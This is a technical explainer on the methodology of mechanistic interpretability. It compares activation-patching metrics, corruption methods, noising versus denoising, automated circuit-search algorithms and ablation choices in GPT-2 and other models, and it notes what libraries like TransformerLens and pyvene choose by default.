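Probability and KL divergence give the component a nonzero score, while logit difference gives it a score of zero. Logit difference is the right metric for studying how the model distinguishes Paris from Rome, because the component affects both equally. But it would miss the component in a study of how the model predicts that a city should come next. Zhang and Nanda make the case for logit difference using the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. They argue that such a head matters for the sentence but isn't part of the circuit that picks the right name.

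Probability also compresses differences near 0 and 1. With only two possible tokens, the probability of the right answer is

P(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD))

If the logit difference starts at 8 and drops by 2, the probability moves from 0.9997 to 0.9975. If it starts at 2, the same drop moves the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. Two components that reduce the logit difference by the same amount can therefore have very different effects on the probability, depending only on the starting logit difference. When a researcher averages changes in probability over many prompts, the prompts that start with a small logit difference will dominate the average.

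Because probability is compressed near 0, it can miss components that hurt performance. In the name task with replacement, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for a harmful head was a change of −0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so probability missed it, although logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. With noise, the right name had a probability of 0.13 in the corrupted run, so a patch could lower it further, and probability detected the head.

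Zhang and Nanda tested this explanation by replacing all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. As expected, the probability metric now failed to detect either harmful head, 10.7 or 11.10, but logit difference still detected both.

The choice of score also affects the evidence for the claim that facts are located at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of feedforward layers at that token by their total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when noise was used with logit difference.

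The formula above suggests one reason. Starting from a logit difference of −4, a patch that adds 2 raises the probability by 0.10, and a patch that adds 4 raises it by 0.48. Doubling the effect on the logit difference makes the effect on the probability nearly five times as large, so the strongest location stands out more in probabilities than in logits.

Some studies use scores of their own. For arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues averaged two relative changes, one of which is

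(P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)) / P_corrupted(r)

When Zhang and Nanda applied this score with replacement, they got an extremely pronounced peak. They traced it to the score's denominator, the right answer's probability on the corrupted input, which replacement usually makes very small. An increase from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as 10, while an increase from 0.100 to 0.110 counts as 0.1, although both add one percentage point. Noise usually left the right answer with a higher probability, so the score exaggerated less and the peak was much milder.

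Zhang and Nanda generally recommend logit difference and advise against probability. They consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. Logit difference requires a wrong answer to compare with the right one. Replacement supplies it, because the corrupted prompt's right answer is wrong for the original prompt. Noise does not, so in their noise experiments they used the wrong answer from the replacement prompt.

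A patch can also raise the logit difference score just by damaging the model. If the clean run has a logit difference of 4 and the corrupted run has −4, a patch that made all the logits equal would bring the difference to 0. The formula would then give 0.5, as if the patch had restored half the behaviour. Checking whether the probability of the right answer has gone up guards against this, so it is worth reporting probability alongside logit difference, even if probability should not be the main score.

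### What the libraries supply

TransformerLens and nnsight have no default for either choice. But the worked example in TransformerLens' documentation swaps one landmark for another, so a newcomer who follows it will use replacement.

pyvene offers a ready-made class for noise. In the list at Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.interventions*, its signature reads NoiseIntervention(**kwargs), which means that it accepts optional settings without naming them. A reader can't tell from this whether the size of the noise has a default. It presumably does, since the code that Wu and colleagues print leaves the size out, but anyone who wants to know the number has to read the source code.

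One of pyvene's tutorials, *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), does show the number. It reproduces the Space Needle example and hard-codes the noise level as 0.13462981581687927. Arora explains that this is three times the standard deviation of embeddings over a large dataset, but the code doesn't calculate it, so it stays the same if a user loads a different model. The noise works well for the example, cutting the probability of "Seattle" from 97.6% to 2.6% while the most likely continuations are still mostly the beginnings of city names.

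The tutorial also uses one draw of noise from a fixed random seed, whereas Meng and colleagues averaged over ten, and it scores the output by probability. It generates noise for exactly four tokens, the length of "The Space Needle". The user will notice this setting because a subject of a different length should cause an error, but an unsuitable noise level causes none.

The right noise level varies widely between models. Meng and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, to match the size of those models' embeddings. The constant in the pyvene tutorial is more than five times their value for GPT-J. A user who switched to GPT-J and kept the tutorial's constant would add much more noise than they did, while appearing to run the same experiment.

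The constant would be too small for other models. *Intervening on Vision-Language Models* (Arora, 2023) applies causal tracing to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and sets the noise level to 1.0. The tutorial also tries other levels on a question about the colour of an animal, to which BLIP answers "brown" with a probability of 88.9%. The table gives the probability of "brown" after patching, averaged over all layers and positions.

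| Noise level | Average probability of "brown" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.95% |
| 0.5 | 59.44% |
| 1.0 | 11.18% |
| 2.0 | 5.78% |
| 5.0 | 4.00% |
| 10.0 | 5.99% |
| 20.0 | 4.40% |

At 0.1, close to the GPT-2 XL constant, the noise does nothing, so a patch has nothing to restore. Above 2.0, adding more noise barely changes the average. These results come from one question about one picture, but a similar sweep takes only a few minutes and shows whether the corruption is working. Arora also repeated the experiment ten times at 1.0 with fresh noise, and the averages ranged from 7.5% to 9.8%. A single draw is therefore enough to show that the corruption works, but not to compare locations whose effects differ by one or two percentage points.

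### Copying the rule

Later studies have also copied the rule of three standard deviations, which suits other models better than the fixed number does because σ varies with the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied the rule to 501 facts in GPT-J, with ten draws of noise, and found that feedforward blocks were important at the last subject token, as in GPT-2 XL. It also found that attention had a strong effect in the earliest layers, which GPT-2 XL had not shown.

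*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It estimates σ once for each model, from the embeddings of subject tokens. In all four models tested, feedforward blocks again mattered in the early to middle layers at the last subject token. A gradient-based analysis and one that disables feedforward blocks both point to the same place. This agreement makes it less likely that noise alone created the pattern, but it doesn't establish how high the peak should be.

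The factor of 3 has little support. Meng and colleagues showed that a factor of 1 was too small for GPT-2 XL. A factor of 3 gave them a measurable effect, but they did not derive that value.

Descriptions of the method also differ on which tokens receive noise. Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject, and the *causal tracing* tutorial for mlxterp, a newer library, describes the same procedure. Bau Lab instead tells students on a course page to add noise to all token embeddings. Arora's BLIP tutorial also does this, adding noise to all nine tokens of the question. If "is in downtown" is as noisy as "The Space Needle", the model loses the question along with the subject, and patching will also pick out components that work out what is being asked.

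### When the model repairs the input

Activation patching needs a corrupted input that stops the model from giving the original answer, which can be hard to achieve with current models. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, reading comprehension and common sense. They deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences, without changing the right answer. Accuracy fell as they corrupted more of the text, but the models often still answered correctly.

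The range of inputs that counts as normal can differ between models. Garg and Beck also trained small transformers on clean number sequences, then trained one of them further on moderately corrupted sequences. Before the extra training, corrupting 40% of the sequence reduced that model's accuracy to 50%. Afterwards, the same drop required corrupting 90%. Because a corruption that disables one model may have little effect on another, a researcher who copies a corruption method should first measure how much of the behaviour it removes in the model being studied.

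Garg and Beck patched clean activations into corrupted runs. For the language models, they corrupted the input by replacement and misspelling, which keep the tokens aligned. In the first layer of their ten-layer transformer, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the clean positions had the larger effect. The same shift occurred in the large language models, at a depth that varied with the task. A researcher who patches only the altered words would see the effect fade and might conclude that the relevant computation had ended, even though the information had moved to other tokens.

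The study of the ten-layer transformer scored each patch by the average absolute change in the correct answer's logit. This suits its aim of finding where patching has any effect. But the score ignores the direction of the change, so someone who used it to search for a circuit could not tell which heads help and which hurt the correct answer.

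## Activation patching: noising or denoising

Both Meng and colleagues and Zhang and Nanda copied clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). They call the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run, noising.

Noising tests whether the model needs a component's normal activation to produce the behaviour. Denoising tests whether restoring that activation is enough to recover the behaviour, given what the corrupted run still contains. For example, if the corrupted input is "The Colosseum is in", a successful patch only has to change the landmark, because the rest of the sentence is already intact.

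### Two logic gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with a made-up circuit. Components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. C needs correct information from both A and B in the AND version, and from at least one of them in the OR version.

| Activation of A | Activation of B | Output of the AND circuit | Output of the OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
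| Clean | Clean | Right | Right |
| Corrupted | Clean | Wrong | Right |
| Clean | Corrupted | Wrong | Right |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong |

Noising starts in the top row and corrupts one component. In the AND circuit this always makes the output wrong, so noising finds both A and B. In the OR circuit the untouched component keeps the output right, so noising one component at a time finds neither.

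Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one component. In the AND circuit, the output stays wrong because the other component is still corrupted, so denoising one component at a time finds neither A nor B. In the OR circuit, it finds both.

Noising A and denoising B both produce the run in the second row. The conclusions differ only because noising compares that run with the top row and denoising compares it with the bottom row.

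Patching C changes the output in both circuits and in both directions, because C's stored activation already includes the effects of A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequence with a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising finds only the neuron.

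Restoring the neuron alone is enough only because its clean activation already includes the head's effect. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always restores the output, so the researcher learns nothing from it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore interpret a successful denoising patch as finding a cross-section of the circuit, which reveals little about earlier components.

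### How far the directions differ in real models

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turned the gap between the directions into a quantity. Let Y(m, x) be the score when the component has activation m and the model runs on input x. Then

Noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

Denoising effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

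Interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

If a correct output scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, the interaction for A is 1 in the AND circuit and −1 in the OR circuit. If A and B simply add their contributions to the score, the interaction is zero, so noising and denoising A give effects of the same size.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that three things limit the size of the interaction: how far changing the input moves the component's activation, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how nonlinear the later layers are. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, since the residual stream carries earlier results past it.

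They then ranked all attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | 0.513 |
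| Indirect object identification, with no repeated name in the corrupted prompt | 0.509 |

The agreement was lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL. Two researchers who patched the same prompts in opposite directions would therefore have gotten almost unrelated rankings.

Small changes to the prompt probably explain much of the agreement at the top of the table, but symmetry may also contribute. When each prompt has its own right answer, noising one is the same as denoising the other. Copying an activation from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" is noising if the researcher is studying "Paris" and denoising if they are studying "Rome". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) relies on this equivalence when it denoises 160 prompt pairs in Qwen3-4B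 in both directions, which gives the same results as noising and denoising them in one direction.

When the score is logit difference, swapping the roles of the two prompts reverses the sign of the interaction. If a dataset contains every pair in both orders, the interactions cancel, and noising and denoising give exactly the same average effects, however large the interactions are for single prompts. Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts had this form, so with replacement and logit difference, noising would have given them the same averages as denoising. This doesn't hold for their experiments with random noise, because a prompt corrupted with random noise has no right answer of its own.

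### What each direction misses

The last row of the table shows the source of the disagreement, because earlier work had established what many of the heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a clean prompt that repeats a name and a corrupted prompt that uses three different names.

| Heads | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 1 | 12 |
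| Four backup name movers | 4 to 12 | 15 to 128 |
| Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name | 19 to 139 | 2 to 26 |

Denoising head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest denoising effect of any head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so a researcher who used noising alone would have ranked it twelfth.

Denoising had the opposite weakness. Of the nine heads that help to detect the repetition, only head 5.5 ranked in the top 26 (the known circuit has 26 heads), and its effect was just 0.020. Yet Zhang and Nanda, who also used denoising, always found head 5.5 when they corrupted the second "John". Their corrupted prompt still began with "John and Mary", so restoring the signal about which name was repeated could steer the later heads to "Mary". A prompt with three unrelated names has no "Mary" to copy, which probably explains why restoring the signal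 had so little effect there. Whether a component is "sufficient" therefore depends on the corrupted prompt as well as on the component.

Choosing closer prompts to make noising and denoising agree also has a drawback. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, when the corrupted prompt swaps the names, noising would rank all four of the circuit's induction heads, which are among the nine, below 26th place. One of them is head 5.5, which noising ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

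### Backup components

Some components normally do little but take over when another component stops working. In the name task, Wang and colleagues found backup name movers by removing the main name movers as a group and checking which other heads then supplied the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a component and its backup as an OR gate. Noising the original makes it look less important than it is, because the backup restores part of the lost effect. The paper cites a study in which backups restored about 70% of that effect. A head that normally adds 1.0 to a logit would then show a noising effect of 0.3, which is usually still visible.

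The OR gate is only a rough guide. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the four backup heads in the table become more important once the main name movers are disabled. For three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the noising effect changed by at most 0.02. Other heads did behave like backups. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. So a head whose denoising effect exceeds its noising effect isn't necessarily a backup for the component the researcher suspects.

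Noising a larger group of heads can have a smaller effect. Noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but noising only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is noised. A researcher could not have predicted this from the effects of single heads, whether measured by noising or denoising.

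Backups are not present in every circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for them in four models. The study removed the circuit it had found for telling living things from objects, then repeated its circuit search on what was left. The result was close to zero in all four models. The search could still have missed a backup spread over many connections, or one that a different dataset would reveal.

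Denoising can also mislead by finding an ability that the model doesn't use. In the small transformer of *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring the second attention layer's inputs was enough for the model to copy the last item of a sequence. But the first attention layer had already written the answer into the residual stream, so the second layer wasn't necessary for copying it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about images. In one setting, restoring selected components in a run on a plain grey image recovered about 85% of the answers, but the components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of examples.

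### Direction in circuit searches

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising. They added denoising to three of these methods and tested them on GPT-2 small, using the name task, the year task and a grammatical agreement task. Among circuits of the same size, those found with noising alone reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with both, and better than those found with denoising alone.

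The logic gates explain this result. A circuit needs only one branch of an OR gate to produce the right output, so a search that rewards only faithfulness does not reward including the other. The circuit needs every branch of an AND gate, but denoising tends to miss some of them.

The missing OR branches become apparent when the researcher removes the circuit from the model. Removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the behaviour more than removing one of the same size found by noising. Searches that used noising alone also varied more between random seeds. For one method, on circuits of 1,000 connections in the name task, two circuits found by noising differed in about 90 more connections than two found with both directions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a clear gain in faithfulness makes it hard to show that their combined circuits are better. A researcher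 therefore has reason to add denoising when trying to disable a behaviour, but little reason when looking for a small circuit that works.

### How libraries set the direction

The general patching function in TransformerLens is built for denoising, and so are the helpers for attention layers, attention heads, and the heads' queries, keys and values. All of them take arguments named corrupted_tokens and clean_cache. The May 2026 source code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py*, uses the same names. Nanda described the direction of patching as a "surprisingly subtle detail" in *how to think about activation patching*, but users who call a helper never have to choose it.

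The code doesn't check which input is clean, so a user can get noising by swapping them:

`get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos(model, clean_tokens, corrupted_cache, metric)`

The function returns the score of each patched run, not its change from the unpatched run. Suppose the metric is 0 for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run. In ordinary use, a value of 0.8 means that denoising the head restored most of the behaviour, so the head has a large effect. If a researcher swaps the clean and corrupted inputs, 0.8 means that noising the head removed only a fifth of the behaviour. A researcher who still reads the heat map in the old way will pick out the wrong heads.

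pyvene has neutral names instead. In Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, the "base" is the example on which the model runs, and the "source" supplies the activations. One sample call uses "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source. This is noising for a study of "Madrid" and denoising for a study of "Rome", so the user has to decide which question the experiment answers. pyvene can print and save the configuration of an intervention, but the printed example lists layers, components and types of intervention without the two prompts. Sharing that configuration alone would leave the direction unknown.

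nnsight has neither name built in, since the user writes the assignment that replaces one activation with another. The direction is visible to anyone who reads the code, provided the variable names are accurate. Here too, examples can supply a default. Orchestra Research's *nnsight* and skills.cat's *pyvene interventions*, two guides from outside the libraries, both contain code that puts clean activations into a corrupted run. People who learn from the TransformerLens helpers or from these guides will therefore start with denoising, while most circuit searches they read about use noising.

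A library can set a default and still make the choice visible to users. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a library for reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. The library uses noising by default and offers denoising as another named mode. Its documentation explains that noising tests which components must stay intact to preserve the preference, while denoising tests which components alone can flip it.

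### Reporting the direction and running both

A reader can tell the direction of patching if a paper names the prompt that supplied the activations, the prompt on which the model then ran, and the answer that the score favours. The paper also needs to state whether components were patched singly or together, because a group can have an effect that none of its members has alone. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives most of these details in a few sentences. It describes storing activations from one example, inserting them while the model runs on another, and measuring how far performance falls on the second example's answer.

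The name of the technique is a less reliable guide to which operation a study used. Researchers have used "causal tracing" both for Meng and colleagues' method with random noise and for denoising in general, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term. "Necessary" and "sufficient" are also ambiguous. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests necessity by replacing a component's activation with an average, and sufficiency by exchanging activations between a singular and a plural sentence. Comparing that study with one that used noising would mean comparing different operations described by the same word.

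Neither direction is correct in general, and for coarse components a researcher can run both. Each patch takes one run of the model, so patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair, plus the clean and corrupted runs. *Attribution Patching* describes one run per patch as acceptable for coarse patches but impractical for individual neurons or every pair of heads. Its gradient approximation estimates all patches in one direction from two forward passes and one backward pass, and the other direction needs only one more backward pass.

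Noising and denoising can both miss a component if the researcher patches components one at a time. Suppose the output needs D together with either A or B. Noising finds D but not A or B, because either one is enough when D is present. Denoising finds nothing, because restoring any one of the three leaves the output wrong. The researcher would have to noise A and B together to discover that they matter, and a large model has too many possible groups to test them all.

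## Automated circuit search: ablation type, edges and thresholds

Programs that search for circuits take shortcuts because nobody can test every group of components in a large model. Most treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feedforward blocks, with an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so a program can change what one node contributes to another's input without changing what it contributes directly to the rest. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

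An automated circuit search requires choosing whether to remove edges or whole nodes, at which token positions to remove them, what replaces the activation on a removed edge, and how small an effect must be before an edge can be removed.

### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph G and works backwards from the output. At each node it tries to remove every incoming edge in turn, by giving that edge the activation it has on a corrupted input. If H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC removes the edge for good when

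D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

D is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the reduced graph, averaged over prompts, and τ is a threshold the user sets. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the model's edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.001, removing 30,000 edges could in principle raise the divergence to almost 30. The actual total may be far smaller, but the researcher has to measure the finished circuit to know.

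The search order is also a setting. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior, as in an OR gate, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues searched from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and in one of their experiments the order changed the result.

In the Bau Lab course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau calls ACDC's results relatively poor compared with those of a method that uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a model to keep. He thinks ACDC is well known mainly for framing circuit discovery as a task that a program can perform, with researchers scoring its results against known circuits.

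### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with the gradient approximation from *Attribution Patching*. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives each edge the score

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

where e is the activation on the edge and L is the measure of the model's output. The score approximates the effect of patching the edge. The program calculates all the scores at once, then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores, so k takes over the role of τ.

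Take an edge with a single number as its activation. Its clean value is 3 and the gradient is 0.5.

| Replacement | Value | Estimated effect | With a cut-off of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (0 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.5 | Keep |
| Mean over many prompts | 2 | (2 − 3) × 0.5 = −0.5 | Drop |
| Value on one other prompt (resample) | 1 | (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.0 | Keep |

The model and the prompt are the same in all three rows, but the edge belongs to the circuit in only two of them.

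Averaging can also move the edge across the cut-off. If three other prompts give the values 1, 5 and 0, their mean is 2 and the three effects are −1, 1 and −1.5. The effects average to −0.5, which is also the score for the mean, so the program removes the edge. But if the program takes absolute values before averaging, the score is 1.17 and the program keeps the edge.

EAP's estimates can be rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching on the Python documentation task and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with EAP overestimating effects about twofold. EAP also fails completely with KL divergence, the score Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. The divergence between the unchanged model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero and EAP estimates zero effect for every edge. A user who moves from ACDC to EAP therefore has to replace KL divergence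 with another score.

Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem of zero gradients with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, an idea borrowed from integrated gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v, for k = 1, …, m

The vectors z_u and z′_u are u's clean and corrupted outputs, while z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient is taken with respect to v's input. Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5 steps, a tenth of Captum's default for integrated gradients.

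The comparison covered six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of EAP's edges led from heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit. The clean-up step deleted these edges, which left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP-IG did not have this problem. But on the name task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used logit difference, while circuits found by actual patching soon passed 0.8.

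The way a program turns scores into a circuit also affects which circuit it finds. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search because taking the highest-scoring edges gave less faithful circuits. They also ranked edges by absolute score. Ranking by signed score would have produced circuits that perform better on the task, but it would have left out components that hurt performance, which are also part of how the model works.

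### What a replacement leaves in place

Zero ablation removes everything an edge carries, whereas mean and resample ablation remove only what varies between prompts. The latter two preserve information that is the same on every prompt, such as the value bias of an attention head.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses a tiny transformer to show how the ablation type changes the circuit. The model's weights are compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the edge belongs to the circuit, but resample ablation replaces them with identical positions from another prompt, so the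 search can drop the edge.

Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, but their searches used resample ablation and did not recover the full circuit. When they used zero ablation, ACDC recovered it perfectly at any threshold. Miller and colleagues instead kept resample ablation and removed the edge from the reference circuit. ACDC and two other methods, which they adapted to work on edges, then all matched the reference perfectly. The searches had appeared to fail because they used a different type of ablation from the one the reference circuit was based on.

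The same problem can affect any benchmark that scores a search by its overlap with a circuit found by hand. It is harder to notice in a trained model because there is no known program to check against.

### How the scores of published circuits move

Faithfulness tests usually keep the circuit intact, ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues identify six choices in designing such a test: the size of the units (such as heads or neurons), whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to ablate the circuit or the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

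Miller and colleagues' main case is Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They had ablated whole nodes outside the circuit, replacing each node's activation with its average over prompts that contain three different names. Miller and colleagues changed one detail of this method at a time.

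| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than with the receiver first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |

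The difference between mean and resample ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges at particular token positions, so an edge-level test at those positions fits their claim best. That test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

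The last row of the table is a choice about arithmetic, whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. When the full model's difference on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage can become very large, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. The circuit they tested matched the model well on average but not on many single prompts, so a good average score can hide large errors in both directions.

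Studies also normalise a circuit's score differently. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, so a circuit with a logit difference of 3 scores 75% if the model's is 4. Hanna and colleagues first subtracted the model's logit difference on the corrupted input from both. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names and gives a logit difference of −4, the same circuit scores (3 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 88%.

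Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One, for Python documentation, had been tested by resampling whole nodes. In edge-level tests, it scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation, so its discoverers might have trusted it more or less if they had tested it differently. It also scored poorly when Miller and colleagues restricted it to its stated token positions, which suggests that relevant computation also happens at other positions.

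In the third case, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was roughly the 33% expected from guessing. With resample ablation, accuracy was 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. The replacement activations come from a prompt that always names an athlete from a different sport, so they push the model towards a wrong answer. This result does not refute the published circuit, which was meant only to show where recall happens, but it does show that "removing" a component can also insert a competing signal.

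The sports and documentation circuits are evidence that mean ablation does not always give results similar to patching from corrupted prompts, although Hanna and colleagues had expected it to. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit with edge ablation if it consists of edges, and at specific positions if it specifies them. They think the right replacement value depends on the question. Zero ablation suits a search that should include how the model decides that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits a search only for how it then picks the right name.

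### Deriving the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that researchers don't have to pick the replacement by convention. They start from a question: how well could the model do on this task without any information from the component? An ablation can lower performance by deleting information the model needs, or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. Their method therefore replaces the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

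a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's output on a prompt X, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The researcher finds a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than a*. Zero and the mean are constants, and a* is by definition the constant with the lowest average loss. Resampling draws a constant at random, so its loss is an average over the constants it might draw. If half the draws give a loss of 0.2 and half give 0.6, resampling gives 0.4, while fixing the better constant gives 0.2. Any loss above that of a* must come from spoofing, because a* carries no information about the prompt either.

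Li and Janson measured how much of the usual scores this accounts for, using the attention heads and feedforward blocks of GPT-2 small on the name task. For comparison, they took each component's activation from the same prompt with random names and all other words unchanged.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss (median) | Rank correlation with the random-name method |
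|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation causes about nine times as much loss as ablation with the best constant. The correlations show that the two methods also rank the components quite differently, which matters more for a circuit search.

For circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. Some advantage over these two methods was guaranteed because optimal ablation minimises this loss. Its loss was also 32% lower than that of the random-name method. This was not guaranteed, because the random-name method uses activations from matching prompts, which still carry information about the original sentence.

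Circuits found by hand provide another kind of evidence. Under the other ablations, automatically found circuits had 70–85% less loss than the manual ones, with fewer edges. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size improved on the manual ones by only 29% on the name task and 42% on the year task. If the manual circuits are roughly right, the large gaps under the other methods probably come from spoofing.

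Li and Janson also replaced the noise in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing with an optimal constant for the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. Under noise, restoring any five attention layers recovered at most 20.2%. Layers that seemed to matter slightly under noise mostly had effects near zero with the constant. Some single attention layers had effects above 8% with the constant, which reduced the need to patch layers in groups.

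Even with this derivation, the researcher must choose which prompts define the task and whether L compares the ablated model's output with the original model's output or with the correct answers. The constant can also encode information that all the prompts share. If every prompt had the answer "Paris", a constant that promotes "Paris" would make a component that supplies this answer look unimportant. The best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit, so ACDC and EAP can't optimise them as they search. Li and Janson use a slower method that learns the circuit and the constants together.

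### What the libraries choose

Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit with their paper. AutoCircuit supports zero, mean and resample ablation, and the settings are explicit in its examples. The sample code in the *AutoCircuit* README passes the ablation type TOKENWISE_MEAN_CORRUPT, which, judging by its name, averages each token position over corrupted prompts. The search example in the documentation sets the gradient to that of the logits and the score to an average difference. Anyone who copies this code also adopts these settings, but can see them in the code.

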